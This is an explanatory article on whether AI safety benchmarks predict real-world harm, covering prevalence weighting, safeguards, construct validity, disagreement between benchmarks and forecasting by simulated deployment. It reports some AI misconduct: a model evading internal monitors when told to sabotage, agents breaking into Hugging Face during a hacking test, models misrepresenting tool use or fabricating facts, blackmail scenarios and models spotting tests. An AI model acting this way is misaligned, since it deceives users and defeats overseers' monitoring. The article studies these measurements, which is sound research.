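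Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 per cent and Claude's at 3 per cent. After accounting for use and for how far the replies fell short, they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. This estimate depends on assumptions about use and severity, and nobody counted actual harm, so it doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts injuries.

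### Weighting by prevalence

A simpler version of the method multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the latter. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of requests and sexual content 5.93 per cent. The products are about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

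Yu and colleagues write that this weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is true for a single kind of request, because the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it need not be true for an overall score. Suppose one model fails on 10 per cent of self-harm requests and 2 per cent of sexual ones, while another does the reverse. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would give them the same score. With the WildChat figures, the second model would fail almost five times as often in use.

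Prevalence weighting could therefore strengthen a correlation that is weak because the test has the wrong mix of requests. But it doesn't account for severity, and most people would consider a bad answer about suicide worse than an explicit story. The weights also have to fit the product. WildChat users may ask for very different things than users of a medical chatbot, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that collections like WildChat are biased samples.

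### Safeguards chosen because of the score

The limit of 0.5 rests on the assumption that the other factors are unrelated to the model's behaviour. If companies respond to worse scores with stricter safeguards, those safeguards can keep harm low and push the correlation to zero or below, even though the benchmark is accurate.

GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out this level for Astra, and it tightened its controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra was its first model to reach the level.

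OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. On OpenAI's own set of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter refusals to users it flags as high-risk, and monitors Astra whenever the model uses software tools for outside customers.

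On these figures, Astra lets through 8.5 per cent of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol lets through 41 per cent. If attackers made the same attempts with both models, Astra would have to do almost five times as much damage per successful attempt to cause the same total harm, even before counting the other safeguards. A study comparing hacking scores with attacks in 2027 could therefore find that the model with the highest score was among the least harmful.

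With five invented models, we can see how far this could go:

| Hacking score | Harm without safeguards | Share let through | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| 80 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 5 |

The correlation between scores and harm is 1 without safeguards and −0.68 with them. Someone who saw only the first and last columns might conclude that the test was misleading.

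### What a study would need to know

If the institute knew the share let through for each model, it could divide actual harm by that share and recover the third model's 30 or the fifth model's 50. To estimate the share, it would need to know how many dangerous requests each model received and how many of them the model refused or a filter stopped. It would also need to know who had access to which abilities, and since when. Astra's testers and its ordinary users are in effect using two different products, so the harm from each group belongs in a separate row.

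A benchmark score also has to come with a description of the safeguards on the model tested. OpenAI's published results for Astra on its new exploit test reflect the access it plans to give security professionals, not the default product. Comparing those results with harm done by ordinary users would confuse two versions of the model.

Even with all these records, dividing by the share let through assumes that safeguards don't change what people try. But some attackers will give up or move to another model, so the requests a company records understate what an unprotected model would face. Others will rephrase a blocked request until it gets through. The restrictions can also drive away harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work by mistake.

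Companies will also miss some of the harmful behavior that gets past their safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

If every high-scoring model has strict safeguards and every low-scoring model has weak ones, comparing models can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the safeguards. The institute would need cases where safeguards differ at the same score, for example because a company tightened its filters without changing the model. Comparing Astra's testers with the public wouldn't work, because people whom OpenAI selected for defensive work are unlikely to attack anyone.

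### Is a link without safeguards of any use?

A forecaster might object that models do have safeguards, so if the scores don't predict harm with safeguards in place, it hardly matters that they would predict it without them.

The objection is right when a forecaster is sure that the safeguards will stay as they are. In that case, an insurer who wants to know which of the five invented models will cause the most harm next year should ignore the correlation of 1 and look at the safeguards instead.

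But the safeguards are there because of the scores. If the companies decided the test was useless and gave every model the loosest safeguards in the table, harm from the fifth model would rise from 5 to 40. The forecast of 5 is correct only as long as somebody acts on the benchmark.

Safeguards also fail. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of losing its safeguards for the whole year, because someone steals it or finds a reliable way round the filters. Expected harm is then 8.2 from the first model and 9.5 from the fifth (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50). Across the five models, the correlation between scores and expected harm rises from −0.68 to 0.34. Deployment risk is expected harm, so it includes the years when safeguards fail, but a study that covers only a year when they hold won't observe that harm.

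In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents' abilities without those safeguards were a better guide to this harm than the public products' record.

Still, a company could use its safeguards to excuse any benchmark that fails to predict harm. Before accepting that excuse, we should ask for evidence that the company tightened the safeguards because of the score, and that the requests they blocked would have led to harm. Without evidence of both, low harm from a high-scoring model is equally consistent with a benchmark that doesn't measure anything dangerous.

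## Do safety benchmarks measure the property they name?

If a benchmark called "refusal" or "bias" measured something else, a study would still find a weak correlation between its scores and harm, even with perfect harm records and a good choice of models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it does. Researchers can check part of a benchmark's construct validity without harm data by comparing it with other benchmarks.

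### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

If two benchmarks both measure refusal, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on benchmarks of different properties should correlate less, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties by several methods each and setting out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose the institute measures two unrelated properties, refusal of dangerous requests and fairness between ethnic groups. It tests each property once with multiple-choice questions and once with written replies that a judge model scores. In every test, the property accounts for 50 per cent of the variance between models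 and random error for 30 per cent. The method accounts for the other 20 per cent, because some models are good at multiple choice and the judge prefers some models' style. The correlation between two tests is then the share of variance they have in common:

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, written | Fairness, multiple choice | Fairness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.7) | | | |
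| Refusal, written | 0.5 | (0.7) | | |
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.2 | 0 | (0.7) | |
| Fairness, written | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (0.7) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. These tests pass both checks because two tests of the same property correlate at 0.5, and two tests that share only a method correlate at 0.2.

Now suppose the method accounts for 50 per cent of the variance and the property for only 20. The two refusal tests then correlate at 0.2, while refusal and fairness correlate at 0.5 when both tests use multiple choice. The reliability of each test is still 0.7, so rerunning the tests would not reveal the problem. But if harm depended entirely on how readily models comply with dangerous requests, the strength of a refusal test's correlation with harm would fall from 0.71 to 0.45.

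Many benchmark papers don't check whether the benchmark measures the property it names. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 53.4 per cent gave some evidence of construct validity, but this could be as little as saying that the tasks came from real work. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others that measure a similar property, 31.2 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where the papers defined the property, 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example.

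### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 test seven safety properties: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

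The researchers dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and another four because scores seemed to depend on whether a model followed the answer format. One of the second four, bAbI, told models to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-word route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Desai and colleagues correlated the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same property was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Among the benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore look safer or less safe than its rivals depending on which refusal benchmark it reported.

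The gap between capabilities and safety was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later, so old, weak models don't explain the result.

### Could noise explain the disagreement?

Desai and colleagues don't report how much scores on these benchmarks vary from run to run. They did four repeated runs of one small model on one benchmark, but only to choose their prompts. Noise could in principle have weakened the correlations.

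Noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.2 only if it were strong enough to lower the reliability of both benchmarks to about 0.25. If a typical model replies safely to 90 per cent of 1,000 independent items, its score has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With that error, reliability would be as low as 0.25 only if the models' true scores had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, which is implausible for models ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. However, some of the benchmarks are much shorter, and the standard error doesn't include errors by the judge.

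A second analysis also counts against noise. Desai and colleagues looked at single items on the 37 benchmarks where each answer is simply right or wrong. Their statistical model gives each AI model a level θ on some trait and each item a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways. One method gave each AI model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by how often a correct answer had a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

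Estimating a separate trait for each benchmark gave an improvement of 0.012 for pairs that tested the same capability and 0.032 for pairs that tested the same safety property. If two benchmarks measured one trait and differed only by noise, separate traits shouldn't help, because a single trait estimated from both sets of answers would be more precise. The safety benchmarks therefore seem to differ in some way that would reappear if the tests were repeated. However, the improvement is small, and the method assumes that each benchmark measures only one trait, which is doubtful for safety.

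The missing reliabilities still matter for particular pairs of benchmarks. If two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.3, nobody can tell whether the true correlation is 0.35 or 0.5, because Spearman's correction requires both benchmarks' reliabilities.

### Properties with several parts

A low correlation between two refusal benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, gives the example of two researchers who study mathematical ability, one defining it as addition and subtraction and the other as multiplication and division. Their tests may give different results even if each measures what its author meant it to.

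Desai and colleagues similarly warn that many safety properties may have several dimensions, in which case the weak correlations in their own results may reflect the property rather than a fault in the tests. They compare this to the Apgar score, which assesses newborn babies by adding up five signs that need not correlate with one another.

The same could be true of safety. Suppose harm is the sum of four unrelated faults that vary equally between models, and four benchmarks each measure one fault perfectly. The benchmarks are uncorrelated with one another, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with harm, and their average has a correlation of 1. Discarding all four because they are uncorrelated would therefore mean losing a perfect predictor of harm.

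Safety benchmarks can disagree by design. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal benchmarks. In the data from Desai and colleagues, the two kinds of benchmark correlate at −0.42 on average, so models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This is good evidence that over-refusal benchmarks add information, and it suggests that refusal benchmarks partly measure general caution.

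### Similar formats, similar rankings

Other disagreements between benchmarks are harder to defend. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks agree more when they measure the same property or when they use the same scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that a program checks against a key, and free text that a judge model scores. In a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared property. When they separated only judge-model scoring from everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for property fell to about zero.

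This result depends heavily on one benchmark. All but one of the refusal tests in the comparison use a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests do, so the effect of the judge is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, in which the model picks one of two options. Its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests, and it correlates at 0.50 with a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test. The format could explain this, but choosing the safer of two answers may also be a different skill from refusing a request.

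The bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison, because several of them score race and gender separately. Correlations between race and gender scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the correlations between different benchmarks must have averaged 0.28 or less, taking race and gender together. Agreement within a benchmark isn't surprising, since models that discriminate by race may well discriminate by gender too. But a developer who measures bias with one benchmark learns little about how the model would do on another.

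### General ability behind safety scores

Capable models do well on most tests, including some that are supposed to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of dozens of models, using a weighted combination of its benchmark results. This score explained around 70 per cent of the differences in performance across capability benchmarks. According to their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, about half of the safety benchmarks also correlated highly with it.

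When a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a company can use it to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper *Safetywashing* is named after this practice. It also points out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

The bias benchmark BBQ illustrates how a model's ability can affect its safety score. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or just bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). The comparison is somewhat unfair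 to BBQ, because the other bias benchmarks correlate only weakly with one another, which sets a low bar for the reasoning benchmarks to exceed. Still, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from their collection that companies published for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

WMDP tests whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, so a low score counts as safe. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refused to answer. In the second case, someone who finds a way around the refusals could still get the knowledge from the model.

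To see whether a benchmark adds anything to a test of capability, we can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures correlate among equally capable models:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is the safety benchmark, 2 is harm and 3 is capability. Suppose a higher benchmark score means a safer model, the benchmark correlates with capability at 0.8, and harm correlates with capability at −0.5 because better models give fewer wrong answers. If the benchmark and harm correlate at −0.4, the numerator is −0.4 − (0.8 × −0.5) = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. The benchmark predicts harm, but a general knowledge test would predict it better.

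A safety score that mostly reflects capability can mislead about some kinds of harm. More capable models may cause less harm through bad medical advice but more through hacking. Models with higher safety scores would then tend to do more hacking damage.

Controlling for capability can also remove too much. A model that knows which drugs interact dangerously gives safer advice because of that knowledge, so comparing only equally knowledgeable models ignores one reason some are safer than others. A developer should control for capability to find out whether its safety training worked, but a regulator who just wants to know which model will do less harm should not.

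### Answering "unsafe" every time

AI agents provide another test of whether safety scores are interchangeable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes.

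R-Judge's main score is called F1. It combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the version Wang and colleagues used, 52.7 per cent of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the safe records, more than any other model, but missed enough unsafe ones that its F1 was only 0.702.

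The choice of score also affects how strongly R-Judge results correlate with capability. F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe has a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, even though both scores are calculated from the same answers.

The benchmarks rank the models very differently. Among the 18 models with results on all three of the larger benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

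These researchers checked for noise. They split each benchmark's items into halves, correlated the two sets of scores and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full test, which was at least 0.96 for all three benchmarks. The correlation between R-Judge and InjecAgent is 0.30, and correcting for such high reliability barely changes it. Chance in the selection of items therefore doesn't explain why the benchmarks disagree. But each model ran only once, and a judge's consistent errors would appear in both halves, so the true reliability may be lower.

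The choice of models had a larger effect. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict across the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, either positive or negative.

One pair of tests did agree. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreak resistance, after the researchers controlled for scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of convergent validity. It also suggests that AgentHarm measures something besides knowledge.

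However, the result comes from 19 models by eight developers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90. OpenAI models graded both tests, which may have made the scores agree more, but the correlation was still 0.67 when a Google model counted the AgentHarm refusals instead.

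Wang and colleagues also found that knowledge scores are a poor substitute for a safety test. Higher knowledge scores correlated with more success on customer-service tasks (0.60 across 20 models), but with less restraint in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation with restraint was −0.16, and its interval included zero. Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently in these scenarios, where o3-mini had a safety score of 0.99 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.19.

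### How disagreement limits the link to harm

None of these comparisons includes harm in real use, but they do limit how well the benchmarks can predict it. If two benchmarks correlate at r, they cannot both correlate with the same measure of harm, across the same models, at more than

√((1 + r) ÷ 2)

For two unrelated benchmarks, this limit is 0.71. Each then accounts for a separate part of the variance in harm, and the two parts can't add up to more than 100 per cent. InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlate at −0.33, so at least one of them must correlate with total harm at 0.58 or less. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the average correlation with harm can't exceed 0.32. Some weak correlations with harm are therefore inevitable when safety benchmarks disagree this much, however accurately we measure everything. (The figure for InjecAgent and AgentHarm is a correlation between rankings, so its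 limit applies to the ranking of models by harm.)

We can't tell from the limit which benchmark is the weaker guide, and both may be useful for different kinds of harm. InjecAgent might predict how often criminals hijack an agent, while AgentHarm predicts how often its own users misuse it. A study that adds all incidents together would make both look like poor predictors. If it counted the two kinds separately, each benchmark could correlate strongly with the harm it is meant to predict.

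We can infer even less about harm from agreement between benchmarks. Two refusal tests may correlate at 0.9 because they use the same judge or both reflect capability, even if neither is related to harm. If one is known to correlate with harm at 0.6, the other's correlation with harm could still be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. A new benchmark would therefore need to be compared with behaviour in real use, even if its scores closely match those of an established one.

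## Does behaviour on a test carry over to real use?

A well-made benchmark can still be a poor guide to what happens after release. The test prompts may differ from the ones users write. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Or it may behave as it did on the test, but people may use its answers in ways the test didn't account for.

### Prompts that earlier models failed on

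Most real requests are harmless, so testers often collect prompts that have caused trouble before. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 out of a million real prompts, and its developer saves those 100 as a test. The next model fails on only 20 of them, but also fails on 200 others that the old model handled well. Failures on the test drop from 100 to 20, even though failures across the million prompts rise from 100 to 220.

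Some of the drop on such a test may also be due to chance. If each of the 100 saved prompts causes misbehaviour half the time, rerunning the old model would produce only about 50 failures.

OpenAI has a test of this kind, Challenging Prompts, which it uses in decisions about releasing models. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so models fail more often on them than in ordinary use. When OpenAI ran deliberately difficult tests on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned readers not to take the results as representative of real-world misbehaviour. But a difficult test could still rank models correctly, or show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last.

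### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this at OpenAI and compared Challenging Prompts with a method that uses ordinary conversations. For the second method, they take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model flags misbehaviour in these replies, and the share flagged is the forecast for real use. After release, the same grader checks a sample of replies that real users received.

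The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The researchers had no earlier conversations from which to forecast GPT-5's behaviour, but they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the other three models. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The sample leaves out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

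### Thirteen large changes

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of forbidden content at three releases. In 13 of these cases, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

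The difference comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers scored as a miss. This seems fair, but without extremism the result would be 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Extremism is also so rare that its rates are very noisy. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 replies corresponds to about four flagged replies in 200,000.

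In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than a coin toss. These mistakes matter less, since the rates changed little and chance could easily have decided the direction. But a developer who sees a predicted increase before a release can't tell whether it belongs with these cases or with the 13 where the rate changed more.

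The simulation also covers kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI has no Challenging Prompts. It predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes across all 20 kinds.

### The preregistered forecasts

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and their statistical tests in advance, so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis looked best afterwards. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's loss is

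loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The less likely the observed count would be if p were the true rate, the larger the loss. The researchers predicted that the simulation would have a lower average loss than two alternatives, one that assumes every rate is the same as it was with GPT-5.2 and one that estimates the rates from Challenging Prompts.

| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
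|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after the release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| The April forecasts, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts preceded the release, and they supported neither prediction. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April. These clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but not the assumption of no change.

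After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation's average loss was slightly higher than that of assuming no change, and its advantage over Challenging Prompts was only just significant. Williams and colleagues say that this last result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the fit after seeing the outcomes.

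Failing to beat the assumption of no change is a serious weakness, since anyone can make that assumption without testing the new model. But nobody can use that assumption to predict that a model will get worse, and the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It came closer to the actual rate than the assumption did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

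The comparison with Challenging Prompts also has a weakness. The test measures the percentage of unsafe replies to difficult prompts, which the researchers had to convert into a rate in real use. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models, and three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4. The conversion is partly responsible for such errors, and a better one might have produced more accurate forecasts from the same test.

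### A correlation of 0.91

Across all 60 pairs of a release and a kind of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlate with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This would be an astonishing result for a safety test if it meant that the test could rank models. Some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show why it doesn't:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
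|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate with the actual rates at 0.88, and the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, correlate with those rates at 0.87. Both correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and these differences were much the same in both models. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, for example, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome.

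A harder test is whether the forecast changes match the actual changes. For GPT-5.4, the two correlate at only about 0.39. Leaving out calculator hacking raises the correlation to 0.73, but that is hard to justify because the simulation's worst mistake was on calculator hacking. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because we measure the forecast and actual changes from the same GPT-5.2 rate, and any noise in that rate affects both.

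The forecasts also ranked the three releases poorly. Comparing each pair of releases on eight of the nine kinds of forbidden content (the forecasts for extremism were tied) gives 24 comparisons, and the forecasts put the releases in the right order in 13 of them. For hate, GPT-5.2 had the highest forecast but the lowest actual rate. The forecasts were 20 for GPT-5.1, 28 for GPT-5.2 and 25 for GPT-5.4, while the actual rates were 38, 18 and 39.

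Yet the simulation correctly predicted that hate would go up, then down, then up again, because it predicts the direction of each change by giving the old and new models the same conversations. The forecast rates for different releases come from different sets of conversations, so a change in what users ask about can change the ranking. A tester who wants to rank models should therefore replay one set of conversations with all of them. Many of the differences between these releases are also small enough to be noise, and three models from one company couldn't show much about ranking.

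Another reason for caution is that the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. Suppose lying about tools and hate are equally common, but the grader wrongly flags 200 harmless replies per 100,000 as lies and only 5 as hate. The grader's mistakes alone would then produce the same large difference between the two in both samples. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Having people check both samples without knowing which was which would show how much of the agreement is real.

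### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users now write different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again after its release, this time on conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. We can then split the error in two:

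forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ actual rate)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and the same simulated conditions, so any gap between them is error from the prompts. The rerun uses the same kind of prompts as real use, so its gap from the actual rate is error from the environment, which includes the software that runs the model and its tools. The two errors can partly cancel. If old prompts double the forecast and the simulated environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is two-thirds of the actual rate.

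The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is surprising, because you would expect people to use a new model differently. It is also good news for OpenAI, because fixing its software is easier than predicting what users will do.

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had looked something up, was the worst case. The habit first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have discovered it before the release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, and it instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Since the prompts account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor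 of at least 8. The researchers suspect the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, and say they have since fixed this.

The miss was a systematic error in one instrument. It was too large to be random, since even in a sample of only 100,000 replies, 35 expected cases would almost never come out as one or two by chance. The researchers could trace the error only because they had the real conversations for comparison. The miss doesn't show that tests of calculator hacking are irrelevant to real use.

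The choice of prompts still affects accuracy. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much weaker models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Using the old conversations, they correctly identified the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing.

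The rates also change after a release. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, they varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. If so, the statistics for one model cover a series of slightly different products, and no single score from before the release could match all of them.

For programming agents, the environment is much harder to imitate, because a reply may depend on hundreds of actions in files and on websites. Running an untested model on the real systems would defeat the purpose of the test. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work. Another model then had to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it picked the simulated record only 11.6 per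 cent of the time. Once the simulating model could consult the original code and past responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Long tasks can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks whose internal users saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests from those incidents. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that test results carry over better when the tests are based on real failures. However, it introduced better monitoring at the same time, so the safer behaviour may not be due to this work alone.

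According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method doesn't work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Deliberately difficult tests are still needed for failures this rare, even if they are bad at predicting how often failures occur in everyday use.

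### Models that recognise a test

Some tests are easy for a model to spot. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

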